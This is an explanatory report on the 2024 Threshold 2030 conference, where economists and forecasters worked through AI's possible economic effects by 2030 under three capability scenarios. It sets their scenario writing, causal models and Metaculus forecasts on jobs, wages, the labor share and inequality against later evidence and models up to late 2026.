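# Threshold 2030: the 2024 conference on AI's economic impacts

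## The conference and its three scenarios of AI in 2030

Threshold 2030 was a conference in Boston on October 30 and 31, 2024, where economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters worked through how AI might affect the economy by 2030. Its hosts were Convergence Analysis, a think tank of nine people that studies how to avert catastrophe from advanced AI, and Metaculus, which runs a website where people forecast future events. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, paid for it. In February 2025 the organizers published about 200 pages of results, over 100 of them the participants' raw writing, together with a short summary.

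*Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) lists four aims. The organizers wanted to understand how economists see the outcomes if AI advances extremely fast, create better frameworks and metrics for AI's economic effects, identify concrete research questions, and build connections and consensus between AI policy experts and leading economists. They chose to ask economists what would follow from extremely fast progress rather than whether they expected it, and that choice shaped much of the program.

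### Hosts, guests and money

Cheng and colleagues report 30 attendees, but Convergence Analysis reports 25 in its March 2025 annual review. The larger number may include the hosts' staff, since the summary lists both Convergence and Metaculus among the seventeen organizations represented. The list also includes Google, DeepMind and OpenAI from the AI industry, the UN and the OECD from intergovernmental bodies, and MIT, Stanford and the SGH Warsaw School of Economics from universities. Most of the rest are funders, think tanks and nonprofits that work on AI and its risks, including FLI. The list has no trade union, central bank or labor ministry, and no employer outside the AI industry.

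The event cost $77,000, or between $2,600 and $3,100 a head depending on which attendance count is right, and FLI's grant was for the same amount. FLI gave Convergence another $280,000 that year through a program on the concentration of power. Based on the figures in the annual review, FLI supplied about 45% of the $800,000 that Convergence raised in 2024.

The choice of attendees is a likelier source of bias than anyone steering the answers. People who spend two days on the economics of AI in 2030 probably take large effects more seriously than the average economist does, and some of them worked for companies whose value depends on such effects. The hosts had a view as well. Convergence Analysis describes the conference as field-building for "AGI economics", where AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. If the guest list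 tilted the results, it probably tilted them toward large effects, yet the group's own forecasts turned out to be modest.

The group was also small, with 25 or 30 people. Metaculus and FLI ran a separate scenario workshop with about 20 participants, five or six of whom answered each question on average, and warned that its forecasts had "low to moderate resilience". The same caution applies to the conference's results.

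### Why scenarios instead of a forecast

Convergence Analysis had advocated this style of work since early 2024. In an essay that February, it argued that nobody predicts AI reliably. Experts disagree widely, and their answers shift with the wording of the question. Forecasters like to start from a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before, but transformative AI has no precedents. One analysis of a 2019 tournament on AI progress found that Metaculus's forecasts only narrowly beat chance, though an analysis of a different set of AI questions was more favorable. The Forecasting Research Institute had AI experts debate existential risks for months with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at prediction, but the two groups' estimates of the risk from AI did not converge.

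Convergence's answer is to use scenario planning, which involves describing several plausible futures and asking how a strategy would fare in each, without relying on any one of them. In the essay and its research agenda, *AI Clarity*, Convergence presents this as a complement to forecasting. One reason it gives is that scenarios help people find the questions worth forecasting. In July 2024 it launched the AI Scenarios Network, with more than 30 researchers. Convergence calls the network a coalition, while CFG, a think tank that took part, calls it an informal study group.

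Planners build scenarios by picking uncertain features of the world that matter for strategy, giving each a few possible values and combining them. Two features with three values each yield nine scenarios. A paper on EU competition law had 486 possible combinations, far too many to reason through individually. Threshold 2030 used a simpler design, with a single feature (how capable AI is in 2030) and three values. That suits a two-day event, but each participant had to fill in how many companies control the best systems, how governments respond and when in the decade the capability arrives. Two people could therefore write very different accounts of the same scenario even if they agreed about AI's capabilities.

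### The three scenarios, tried on an accountant

Cheng and colleagues define the levels as follows.

- Scenario 1, current AI with improved capabilities: AI in 2030 is a more powerful version of 2024's large language models (the kind of system behind ChatGPT), with similar structural limitations. It works mainly in response to human direction and does not take the initiative or act independently.
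- Scenario 2, powerful but narrow AI: AI outperforms people on 95% of well-scoped tasks, those with clear bounds. It does not outperform them at integrating tasks, handling multifaceted responsibilities or communicating with other humans, and it still requires oversight.
- Scenario 3, powerful and general AI: AI outperforms people on all forms of cognitive labor and can function as a "drop-in" replacement in nearly all human jobs.

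Under Scenario 1, for example, an accountant who keeps a mid-sized manufacturer's books could paste a ledger into an AI system and ask for mismatches, or ask for a draft memo on a tax rule. The answers are better than they were in 2024, but the AI acts only when asked.

Under Scenario 2, the AI reconciles the accounts and prepares the tax return better than the accountant would. Someone still has to notice that an invoice contradicts what the sales manager said on the phone, explain a bad quarter to the owner, and check the AI's work. The definition does not determine how many accountants the firm keeps or how to count the 95%. If the remaining tasks take up most of the accountant's day, or are the ones the firm mainly pays for, the job stays mostly intact. If they take an hour a week, one accountant can cover many firms.

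In Scenario 3, AI can do the remaining tasks too, so the firm can give it the whole job, including phone calls and judgment, as it would a new hire. The law might still require a human signature, and the owner might still prefer a person, but these are obstacles to diffusion, the spread of a technology into actual use across firms, sectors and countries. The scenarios specify what AI can do and leave diffusion open. The wording is also ambiguous here, because the definition refers to nearly all human jobs, but superiority at cognitive labor would not by itself replace a roofer or a nurse. A participant who read that phrase literally was also imagining capable robots.

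Scenarios 1 and 2 also leave a gap between them, because Scenario 1 is defined by whether AI acts independently and Scenario 2 by how well it performs compared with people. An agent that closes the accountant's books every month unprompted, but gets one month in four badly wrong, is too independent for Scenario 1 and not good enough for Scenario 2.

### Conditional estimates and unconditional forecasts

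For many of the exercises, the organizers told participants to take the scenarios as given, "withholding their prior expectations" about AI progress. The superforecaster debates suggest that, without this instruction, an economist who thinks Scenario 3 is impossible by 2030 could spend both days arguing that point instead of discussing how such AI would affect wages.

An answer under this instruction is a conditional estimate: what would happen if a given scenario came true. An unconditional forecast is what the forecaster actually expects, with doubts about AI progress included. If the three scenarios covered every possibility, the two would be related like this for, say, the expected unemployment rate *U*:

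E[*U*] = P(S1) × E[*U* | S1] + P(S2) × E[*U* | S2] + P(S3) × E[*U* | S3]

Conditional and unconditional forecasts can differ widely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a participant expects unemployment of 5% under Scenario 1, 8% under Scenario 2 and 25% under Scenario 3, and gives the scenarios probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%. The unconditional forecast is 3 + 2.8 + 1.25, or about 7%. This participant can consistently describe mass unemployment under Scenario 3 and forecast a mild rise overall. The organizers attached no probabilities to the scenarios, so readers cannot determine what the participants expected from the conditional estimates alone.

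Participants made both unconditional forecasts and estimates that assumed a particular scenario. On the first day, they did worldbuilding, writing detailed accounts of a society in which a given scenario holds. They also answered ten forecasting questions on the Metaculus website based on their own beliefs, without assuming a scenario. On the second day, they split into five groups and drew causal diagrams showing which measurable factors raise or lower which economic outcomes. They used these diagrams to produce numbers for 2030, assuming Scenario 3. They also debated the labor share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than owners of capital. On both days, they proposed new forecasting questions. A number from the conference is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which exercise produced it.

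### The scenarios against AI at the end of 2026

Two years after the conference, AI has passed Scenario 1. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once. People still choose the goals, so the part of Scenario 1 about human direction partly holds, but the part about AI not acting independently does not.

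It is harder to say how much of Scenario 2 has arrived. The best-known measure is the "time horizon" used by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about one hour in March 2025, and a doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. The doubling time looks more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times. It found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every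 variation, while a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Models' weaknesses also roughly match those described in Scenario 2. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, a job that takes judgment, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gap is narrowing. METR rates newer models "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, while models a year earlier were clearly below it.

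The 95% figure is the doubtful part. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported in November that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and fail 75% of complex inference coding tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds much worse results when the standard is 80% reliability instead of 50%. An extrapolation from benchmarks put the best models at 26.7 hours, which Naam calculates is 133 times the figure for real work inside OpenAI, or about 12 minutes. An employer deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised will care more that it is dependable only on very short tasks than that it can finish nearly half of its afternoon-long ones.

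These completion rates do not refute Scenario 2 outright, because people also fail at hard tasks and the definition only requires AI to do better than they would. The evidence also comes almost entirely from software and AI research, so it is of little use for judging how AI performs in other fields, such as accounting. On balance, AI in software at the end of 2026 resembles Scenario 2, including in its oversight. It has not been shown to reach 95% there, let alone across the economy, though four years remain until the end of 2030.

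Scenario 3 is further off. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but it would cover only one occupation and would work under human supervision.

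## What participants wrote and modeled when told to assume a scenario

Participants did the first day's worldbuilding alone, in a series of writing exercises, and Cheng and colleagues condensed the results into eight themes.

The summary condenses what participants wrote, which limits what readers can learn from its themes. Convergence Analysis says the conference mapped where experts agree and disagree, but the organizers chose the themes themselves and rarely give counts. They report that most participants expected the countries leading in AI to gain significant advantages, and that a plurality expected large, uneven effects that would be neutral at best for society. On most other points, readers can't tell whether one participant or twenty held a view. The summary also concentrates on the two ends of the range and attaches no finding to Scenario 2, which is unfortunate because AI in software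 now resembles that scenario more than the others.

### Jobs and the 40% figure

Participants expected job losses to depend heavily on the sector. They thought AI would quickly automate transport and tech-heavy fields, while people in skilled physical work and high-prestige roles would mostly keep their jobs and use AI in them. Under Scenario 1, the damage is modest, with some unemployment and lower pay in creative industries. Cheng and colleagues write that under Scenario 3, unemployment reaches 40% and governments respond with universal basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone.

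The 40% figure circulates in two versions. Cheng and colleagues mention "40% unemployment rates" without specifying which workers they mean. An outside commentator quotes a participant who wrote that we "could see" 40% unemployment "in white-collar jobs" by 2030. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) puts 62.4% of US workers in cognitive occupations, meaning management, professional, sales and office jobs. If 40% of them were unemployed and unemployment in other occupations stayed at its usual level, total unemployment would be about 27%. For the total to reach 40% under the same assumption, about 61% of cognitive workers would have to be out of work.

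The white-collar version seems more likely to be the original, since it is in a participant's own words. The organizers may have dropped the qualifier when they condensed the pages, although someone else could have written 40% for the whole economy. Cheng and colleagues present the figure as the top of a range, so it is not an average of participants' views. It also depends on the assumed scenario, so it is not an estimate of how likely mass unemployment is.

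Korinek and colleagues offer a rough check on the size. Their paper, published by an institute of the AI developer Anthropic, also assumes scenarios for 2030 and gives them no probabilities. In the most extreme one, AI affects about half of the tasks that cognitive workers did in 2025, firms automate 90% of that work outright, and no new tasks appear for people. The effect on jobs then depends on how fast pay adjusts:

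| How cognitive wages adjust | Cognitive wages, compared with no AI | Unemployment, cognitive workers | Unemployment, all workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | −42.2% | 2.6% | 3.1% |
| Half the gap closes each year (the paper's main case) | −11.5% | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Very slowly | +2.8% | 24.0% | 15.2% |

If employers can cut pay freely, nearly all office workers stay employed at much lower wages. A participant who wrote of 40% unemployment was therefore also assuming that pay would not fall far enough to keep people in work. The paper does not rule out 40%, since AI in Scenario 3 could do all cognitive work rather than half of it. The paper's model also leaves out the spiral in which unemployed people spend less and others lose their jobs as a result.

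### Pay, ownership and prices

Participants expected labor's share of economic output to fall as owners of capital take more of it. Wage structures change only slightly under Scenario 1, while under Scenario 3 AI displaces people almost completely in cognitive fields.

Workers' total pay can hold steady even when labor's share of income falls. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, that share drops from 60% to 45%, but the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI, so workers as a group earn about the same either way (0.45 × 1.32 ≈ 0.60). Capital owners receive the entire gain. Total pay in cognitive occupations is 31% lower than without AI, while wages in all other occupations are 34% higher because labor there becomes scarce. Participants also expected wages to rise in some service professions. The model's results support this, but the model leaves out robots that could do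 the same work.

Participants expected capital owners, tech companies and skilled professionals to accumulate wealth. Including skilled professionals is odd if AI is as capable as in Scenario 3. A lawyer whom AI outperforms at everything could still gain from owning shares, or from a rule that only licensed lawyers may sign certain documents, but would gain little from skill. Gains for skilled professionals fit the two milder scenarios better, but the organizers don't separate the scenarios when they report this theme.

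Participants thought AI would lower prices, first and most in digital and knowledge-intensive services and less in sectors that depend on physical resources. They doubted that this would make everyone much richer. Demand may be inelastic, meaning that people buy little more when prices fall. A household that pays $20 for its tax return instead of $200 still files only one. The gains might also go to particular groups. A family that spends most of its money on rent and food benefits less from cheap legal advice than a company that buys it every week.

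### Diffusion, government and social reactions

Participants expected infrastructure and institutional inertia to slow AI's spread even in the advanced scenarios. They foresaw uneven adoption across industries and regions, and possibly geopolitical tension over who benefits. This is hard to reconcile with 40% unemployment by 2030, which would require employers to have already replaced large numbers of workers. One person could believe both if the AI arrived early in the decade or a few large sectors adopted it very fast. More likely, different people wrote the two claims, and the themes combine at least two incompatible pictures of Scenario 3.

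Participants' accounts of government ranged widely too. At the mild end, AI makes bureaucracies more efficient and helps democratic governments analyze policy. Under Scenario 3, AI systems largely set the political agenda, and people oversee only critical decisions. Politicians would have to give up a lot of power in a few years for that to happen, and better AI alone does not explain why they would, since a minister can take excellent advice from an AI system and still insist on choosing what the government works on.

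Participants saw the law moving from treating AI agents as tools, as it does today, toward giving them limited legal personality in high-stakes uses. This status would be similar to that of a corporation, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. They considered human-like rights unlikely by 2030. The pressure for change would come from AI systems doing legal, financial and government work, where someone has to answer for mistakes. Corporate-style status would not by itself ensure that damages get paid, since an AI agent, like a company, could pay them only if it had assets.

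Participants expected the public to demand redistribution and AI regulation and to turn toward local labor. Many people might also lose the identity and sense of purpose they got from work. Under Scenario 3, UBI or cooperative forms of work gain support as conventional employment declines. The outside commentator quotes a much darker account, in which the average person in a major city lives at subsistence level, "as if in a favela", and relies on AI interfaces for basic services. These accounts could assume the same AI but differ over whether governments share out the gains, which the scenarios left open. Assigning a scenario helps expose such disagreements because participants cannot attribute them to different views of AI progress.

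### How the causal diagrams work

Participants chose which of the second day's five groups to join, and each group modeled one economic outcome. Their diagrams start from observables, which are quantities that someone could look up in 2030. These feed into intermediate variables, which are harder to measure directly and which feed into the economic outcome. The groups also identified the factors that good outcomes most depend on.

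One chain runs like this:

median clinical trial duration in 2030 → regulation around AI drug-testing → total factor productivity

Total factor productivity, or TFP, is the part of output growth that more labor and more capital do not explain. Whelan (2021), in *Growth Accounting*, gives the standard formula:

TFP growth = *g*<sub>Y</sub> − α × *g*<sub>K</sub> − (1 − α) × *g*<sub>L</sub>

Here *g*<sub>Y</sub>, *g*<sub>K</sub> and *g*<sub>L</sub> are the growth rates of output, capital and labor, and α is capital's share of income, which many studies set at one third. Suppose output grows by 3% in a year, capital by 3% and labor by 0.6%. TFP growth is then 3 − 1 − 0.4, or 1.6%. Whelan cites official US figures for TFP growth of 1.4% a year from 1995 to 2007 and 0.5% from 2007 to 2019.

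The first arrow in the chain makes more sense as measurement than as cause and effect, since rules affect the length of trials more than the reverse. People can look up how long trials last and infer something about how permissive drug regulation is, which they can't observe directly.

The probable causal chain starts with AI proposing many more candidate drugs, each of which still has to go through years of tests on people. If regulators accept evidence from AI in place of some of that testing, trials get shorter. A drug company then gets more approved treatments from the same laboratories and staff, and more output from the same inputs means higher TFP. Whelan makes the general point that TFP can rise or fall when governments remove or impose regulations, even without new inventions.

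Each link can fail. Trials might get shorter because AI finds suitable patients faster, with no change in the rules, and a forecaster who relied on trial length would then draw the wrong conclusion about regulation. The effect in the last link is also small. If drug-making accounts for 1% of the economy and produces 50% more from the same inputs after five years, the direct effect on TFP is about 0.5% in total, or 0.1% a year. A large rise would need many similar chains in other industries.

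TFP is a noisy outcome as well. The OECD warns that because TFP is a residual, it also picks up measurement errors and the business cycle. Output is especially hard to measure in the non-market sector, which in many countries includes much of health care, so part of the benefit of better drugs might never appear in TFP.

### What the five groups modeled

| Outcome | Main factors in the model |
|---|---|
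| Total factor productivity | Workers' skill in using AI; quality and reliability of AI; accumulation of knowledge; market structure; allocation of labor and capital |
| Diffusion of AI, as the share of cognitive work it automates by 2030 | Access; regulation; implementation; cost |
| Income inequality, as the Palma ratio | Labor factors; capital factors; how easily AI substitutes for workers |
| GDP of developing countries | Supplying energy and natural resources for AI; productivity gains; long-term tourism by remote workers; lost demand for exports |
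| Quality of life, based on the OECD Better Life Index | Physical safety; physical health; mental health; economic health; environmental health |

The TFP group expected AI to raise productivity significantly by speeding up scientific discovery, cutting production costs and allocating resources better. Its most distinctive idea was that a company can reassign AI labor almost instantly, while human workers take time to move to where they are most useful. The group saw restrictive regulation, inertia and slow diffusion as the main obstacles.

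Korinek and colleagues' results suggest that the group was right about the direction but may have expected too much from discovery, at least by 2030. In their extreme scenario, TFP is 13.4% higher than without AI, but the stock of ideas is only 0.6% higher because physical tasks, such as clinical trials, still hold research back. The researchers consider their estimate for innovation a likely lower bound, since they omit some of the ways automated research could accelerate itself. In the same scenario, the economy grows much more than TFP does, largely because the capital stock is 56% bigger. When servers replace office workers, growth accounting records much of the gain as extra capital, which TFP doesn't capture.

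In the diffusion group's model, access to AI depends on geopolitics and on the gap between open models, which anyone can download, and closed ones. Regulation could slow AI's spread through new labor protection laws or speed it up through looser rules on clinical trials. Implementation depends on whether people trust AI and how much of the information needed for a job exists in digital form. Cost covers energy, algorithmic efficiency, and the price of AI relative to a human worker. The group expected early-adopting firms and technologically advanced economies to pull ahead.

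This model matters most for the other four. Under Scenario 3, AI can by definition do all cognitive work, so the share it actually does depends only on diffusion. No standard statistic records that share, so the lack of data, one of the organizers' main conclusions, is most obvious here. Korinek and colleagues had to estimate a starting point by combining records of how people use Anthropic's assistant Claude with a US Census Bureau survey of firms. Their figures imply that people used AI for about 1.4% of the work in the US economy in mid-2026.

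### Inequality and the Palma ratio

The Palma ratio is the income share of the richest 10% divided by that of the poorest 40%. At a value of 2, the richest 10% receive twice as much as the poorest 40% (Our World in Data, *Palma ratio*, 2026). In an invented country where the richest 10% receive 30% of all income, the middle 50% receive 50% and the poorest 40% receive 20%, the ratio is 30 / 20, or 1.5. If AI moves 6% of national income from the middle to the top, the ratio rises to 36 / 20, or 1.8. If the same amount moves from the middle to the bottom instead, the ratio falls to 30 / 26, or about 1.15.

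The middle half loses equally in both cases, yet the ratio rises in one and falls in the other. This is a serious drawback for studying AI that replaces office work, because many of the people harmed may be in the middle. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, income from capital is 81% higher than it would be without AI, which would mostly benefit the top, and wages outside the cognitive occupations also rise. The Palma ratio might then change little even as office workers' pay collapsed.

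The group's own model has three sets of causes. Labor factors include access to AI and how easily people move between jobs or up the income ladder. Capital factors include the cost of deploying AI and the behavior of the stock market. The third set covers how far AI replaces workers or makes them more productive, and how many people leave the labor force. The group predicted that wealth would concentrate among tech companies, shareholders and skilled professionals. The ratio would capture only part of that because it measures income (or consumption, in most poorer countries) rather than wealth. A shareholder whose stock doubles in value may have no extra income until they sell it.

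A submodel of this one covered the growing gap between returns on capital and income from labor. The group applied it to transport, looking at self-driving cars, robot maintenance and the consolidation of ride-hailing fleets. Ride-hailing drivers today often own their cars, so they earn a little from capital as well as from labor. If a company runs a self-driving fleet, the driver loses both kinds of income. Some of the fare goes to the people who maintain the vehicles, and the rest goes to the fleet's owners or to passengers through lower prices. Competition between fleets would decide how owners and passengers split that share, so consolidation matters as much here as the self-driving technology.

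### Developing countries and quality of life

The group working on developing countries argued that these countries would do more than receive AI from abroad. They could supply energy and natural resources to the AI industry, become more productive by using AI, and attract remote workers as long-term visitors. But richer countries would buy fewer of the goods and services they have traditionally bought there.

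The group used India as its test case. AI would disrupt the country's outsourcing industry, which sells the kind of cognitive work that becomes cheap in Scenario 3, but could improve public services and raise productivity in services, industry and agriculture. The group thought India's large pool of tech workers would allow it to adopt AI selectively. The obstacles it identified were limited internet infrastructure, the urban-rural divide, and politics. Whether India gains overall depends on whether using cheap AI at home adds more to its economy than it loses in exports, which can't be determined from the factors the group listed.

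Some of these ideas suggest that participants found it hard to keep assuming Scenario 3. If AI outperforms people at all cognitive labor, there should be far fewer remote workers to become tourists, and a pool of programmers is a much smaller advantage. The TFP group treated workers' skill at using AI as the main determinant of human capital, though a drop-in replacement for a worker needs no skilled user. The organizers required Scenario 3 only for the numerical estimates, so the diagrams may have been meant to cover milder cases too. If participants reasoned the same way when making the estimates, their numbers are for something closer to Scenario 2.

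The last group used the OECD Better Life Index, which compares countries on well-being as well as income. It thought that by 2030 society could face fundamental difficulties adapting to life after work. Its model covers risks to physical safety, directly from autonomous weapons and war and indirectly from social manipulation and civil unrest. Physical health might suffer from new threats and from people being less active. Economic health depends on earnings and job security, and environmental health on a stable biosphere, clean air and water, and access to green space.

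The group's model includes both harmful and beneficial influences on mental health. People who lose their jobs may lose their sense of purpose, but stronger safety nets and more free time could make them better off. Which effect is larger probably depends on how people lose their work. Someone whose hours fall while their pay holds up, or who welcomes early retirement, is in a very different position from someone laid off at 50 without an income, and an unemployment rate doesn't show the difference.

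## What participants forecast from their own beliefs

On the first day, participants answered ten Metaculus questions. Some were about jobs and incomes, and others were about AI itself, such as how many of the ten most important machine learning advances of 2025 to 2030 an AI system will have discovered.

Cheng and colleagues report that for 2030 the group expected 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers, a 2% increase in world unemployment, a stable labor share and a $2.56 rise in global median income. They call these forecasts relatively conservative. The $2.56 is almost certainly per day, or about $930 a year, since participants elsewhere asked about median income per day. The 2% probably means percentage points, because world unemployment was about 5% in 2024 and 2% of that is only a tenth of a point. The newsletter One Percent Rule gives the group's median forecast for unemployment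 as 6.39%, a rise closer to one and a half points, so the organizers seem to have rounded up.

Metaculus also opened versions of the questions to the public. The public median is the same as the participants' in *What will be the global number of full time programmers* (2024) and very close to theirs in *What will the total world unemployment rate be in 2030?* (2024). Metaculus put the question about workers whom AI replaces "end to end", meaning that it does the whole job, to participants in *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* and to the public in *What % of current workers will be replaced by AI systems* (2024).

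| Outcome in 2030 | Participants | Public version |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers worldwide, compared with 2024 | −9% | −9% (−26% to +18%), 28 forecasters |
| World unemployment | 6.39% | 6.44%, 24 forecasters, October 2025 |
| Workers replaced end to end by AI | 9.75% (4.28% to 19.9%), 15 forecasters, June 2026 | 14.1% (6.23% to 27.6%), 22 forecasters, July 2025 |

The ranges run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so the forecasters collectively saw an even chance that the answer would fall inside them. They were unsure whether the number of programmers would rise or fall, and gave a 15% chance that it would grow by more than half, so "a slight decrease" describes their forecast poorly.

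The samples are tiny. Fifteen forecasters is half the conference or a little more, and those who answered may differ from those who didn't. The site's aggregate is a median that gives recent forecasts more weight, according to Metaculus' *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub*, so two or three changed forecasts could move it noticeably. The participants' 9.75% may also include revisions made after the conference. I would not read anything into the gap between 9.75% and 14.1%.

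### Replaced workers and unemployed workers

Participants could consistently expect AI to replace a tenth of workers and unemployment to rise by only a point and a half, because the unemployment rate counts only people who want a job and are searching for one. Take 100 people in the labor force, 95 of them employed. If AI replaces 9.75% of the 95, about nine people lose their jobs, but the number of unemployed rises only from 5 to 6.4. So roughly 85% of the replaced workers must have found other work, retired or stopped looking.

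The two forecasts can therefore both hold, but only if the labor market absorbs replaced workers very well. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a September 2026 presentation of the model by Korinek and colleagues, includes a middle scenario in which 2.5% of US workers have to leave knowledge work by 2030. By then 1.8% have moved to another kind of occupation and 0.7% still need to, an absorption rate of 72%. The conference forecasts imply almost four times as many replaced workers and a higher absorption rate.

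That could still happen. Some of the replaced workers would have retired by 2030 anyway, and an employer can give a person's whole job to AI and move that person to a different one. Forecasters may also have answered the questions separately and never compared their answers.

### Why the forecasts were milder than the scenarios

Participants may have thought Scenario 3 unlikely, in which case even a catastrophe under it would barely affect their forecasts. The organizers didn't collect probabilities for the scenarios, but Karger, Kuusela and colleagues later did so for similar ones in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). They asked 69 economists for unconditional forecasts, for forecasts under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and for the probability of each scenario. On average, the economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% probability. That scenario resembles Scenario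 3 but assumes more capable robots, which can work in any home or factory.

Even when economists assumed the rapid scenario, they forecast unemployment of only 6%, far below 40%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey. The scenario's low probability therefore only partly explains their low unemployment forecasts. They expected a larger effect on labor force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. They forecast that it would fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050, and attributed about half of the decline by 2050 to AI.

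The organizers' explanation is slow diffusion, and the surveyed economists gave similar reasons. Electricity, cars and personal computers were in widespread use for decades before productivity rose. Power plants and data centers take years to build, and some work will still depend on people. Patrick Molgaard, a professional forecaster at Metaculus, points out in *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* that employment of photographic process workers took from 2010 to 2015 to halve, even though digital cameras had already made most of their work obsolete.

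But the scenarios didn't specify how quickly AI would diffuse, so anyone who expected slow diffusion could have written that into Scenario 3, and some participants did. The writing exercise itself probably explains much of the remaining difference. Someone asked to describe a society in detail picks one possible future, and can reasonably write "could see 40% unemployment" even if that future has only a one-in-ten chance. A forecast also has to account for the other possible futures.

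A published median can hide a substantial chance of very high unemployment. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of 40% unemployment and a 90% chance of 6%. The mean is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 6, or 9.4%, while the median is 6%. If the chance of 40% unemployment rises to 49%, the mean reaches almost 23%, but the median is still 6%. A government planning its unemployment insurance would care a great deal about that difference.

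The replacement forecast shows some sign of such a tail. Its 75th percentile is 10 points above the median, while its 25th percentile is only 5.5 points below. Participants as a group therefore gave a one-in-four chance that AI will replace more than about a fifth of workers. That would be an enormous change in a few years, though still well short of the worst outcomes in the written accounts.

Forecasters have been too cautious about AI before, which is one reason to distrust the mild forecasts. *Assessing near-term accuracy*, a check of 38 forecasting questions that resolved by mid-2025, found that subject experts and superforecasters had both underestimated AI progress. If participants made the same mistake, correcting it might change their economic forecasts less than expected. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mostly because they had different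 beliefs about how highly capable AI would affect it, and less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

### The labor share debate

On the second day, participants split into two groups, one arguing that the labor share would rise by 2030 and the other that it would fall.

The group arguing that labor's share of income would rise said that AI would take time to spread, that it would make workers more productive and increase competition, and that the "true labor share" could rise as goods get cheaper. Slow diffusion is a reason to expect little change rather than a rise. Cheaper goods let workers buy more, but their share of income can still fall. The productivity argument is better, but higher productivity raises the labor share only if pay grows faster than output.

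The other group argued that AI was shifting from complementing workers to substituting for them, and that this would accelerate as capabilities improved. They pointed to call centers, content creation and transport. They also noted that labor's share falls if GDP grows while total pay stays flat.

That last point is arithmetic, because the labor share is total pay divided by GDP. If GDP starts at 100 and total pay at 60, the share is 60%. After five years of 3% annual growth, GDP is 115.9. If total pay is still 60, the share has dropped to 51.8%. If pay grows by 2% a year, to 66.2, the share still drops to 57.1%, so it can fall without anyone losing a job or taking a pay cut.

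Participants came to expect a roughly stable labor share in 2030, but they were much less certain about later years. Skeptics of a large change argued that the share had historically been flat, even through the internet revolution. For the United States, that was already out of date. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports that Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that the share stayed between 60% and 65% after World War II but began to fall in 2001. So it was flat while the internet was arriving, then fell during the two decades in which companies reorganized around it. The timing doesn't establish that the internet caused the decline, but it makes the internet a poor example of a technology that didn't affect the labor share.

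The Bureau of Labor Statistics' measure of the labor share stood at 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby, *A new low for American workers*, 2026). By the second quarter of 2026 it had fallen to 52.8%, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Productivity and Costs*, 2026). Over the preceding year, output per hour rose 2.2% while hourly pay, after inflation, fell 0.1%, which is the mechanism the second group described.

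A different measure, employee compensation as a share of gross domestic income, shows the same thing. It was 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) adds that 2026 could become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

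AI is unlikely to have caused most of the fall in labor's share of income, which started two decades before ChatGPT. By Korinek and colleagues' figures, AI's share of US work was still tiny in mid-2026. Barr said changes in how statisticians divide income between labor and capital explain part of the decline, though a downward trend remains after adjusting for them. He listed technology, industries dominated by fewer companies, and workers' weaker bargaining power as possible causes. GDN Online also lists globalization.

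The participants forecast the global share, so US data can't refute their forecasts. They could also be right that AI will have only a small effect by 2030 but wrong about the share, because it was already falling for other reasons.

### Later forecasts and models

By the end of 2026, the conference could be compared with larger exercises. Some of these are forecasts, while Anthropic's scenarios come from a model.

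| Source | Kind of estimate | Assumption about AI | Result for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Unconditional forecast | Own beliefs | GDP grows 2.5% a year |
| Karger and colleagues, economists | Conditional forecast | Rapid progress by 2030 | GDP grows 3.5% a year |
| Metaculus, December 2026 | Unconditional forecast | Own beliefs | Employment in 2030 is 0.9% below 2025 |
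| Metaculus, December 2026 | Conditional forecast | AI benchmarks stagnate | Employment in 2030 is 0.9% above 2025 |
| Anthropic, "modest" | Model | AI does 4% of tasks by 2030 | GDP 1.6% higher than without AI; labor share 59.4% |
| Anthropic, "substantial" | Model | AI does 12% of tasks by 2030 | GDP 8.3% higher; labor share 56.1%; unemployment 4.6% |
| Anthropic, "extreme" | Model | AI does nearly a third of the work by 2030 | GDP 32.4% higher; labor share 45.2%; unemployment nearly 12% |

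The task shares and the unemployment rates for Anthropic's scenarios are from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*.

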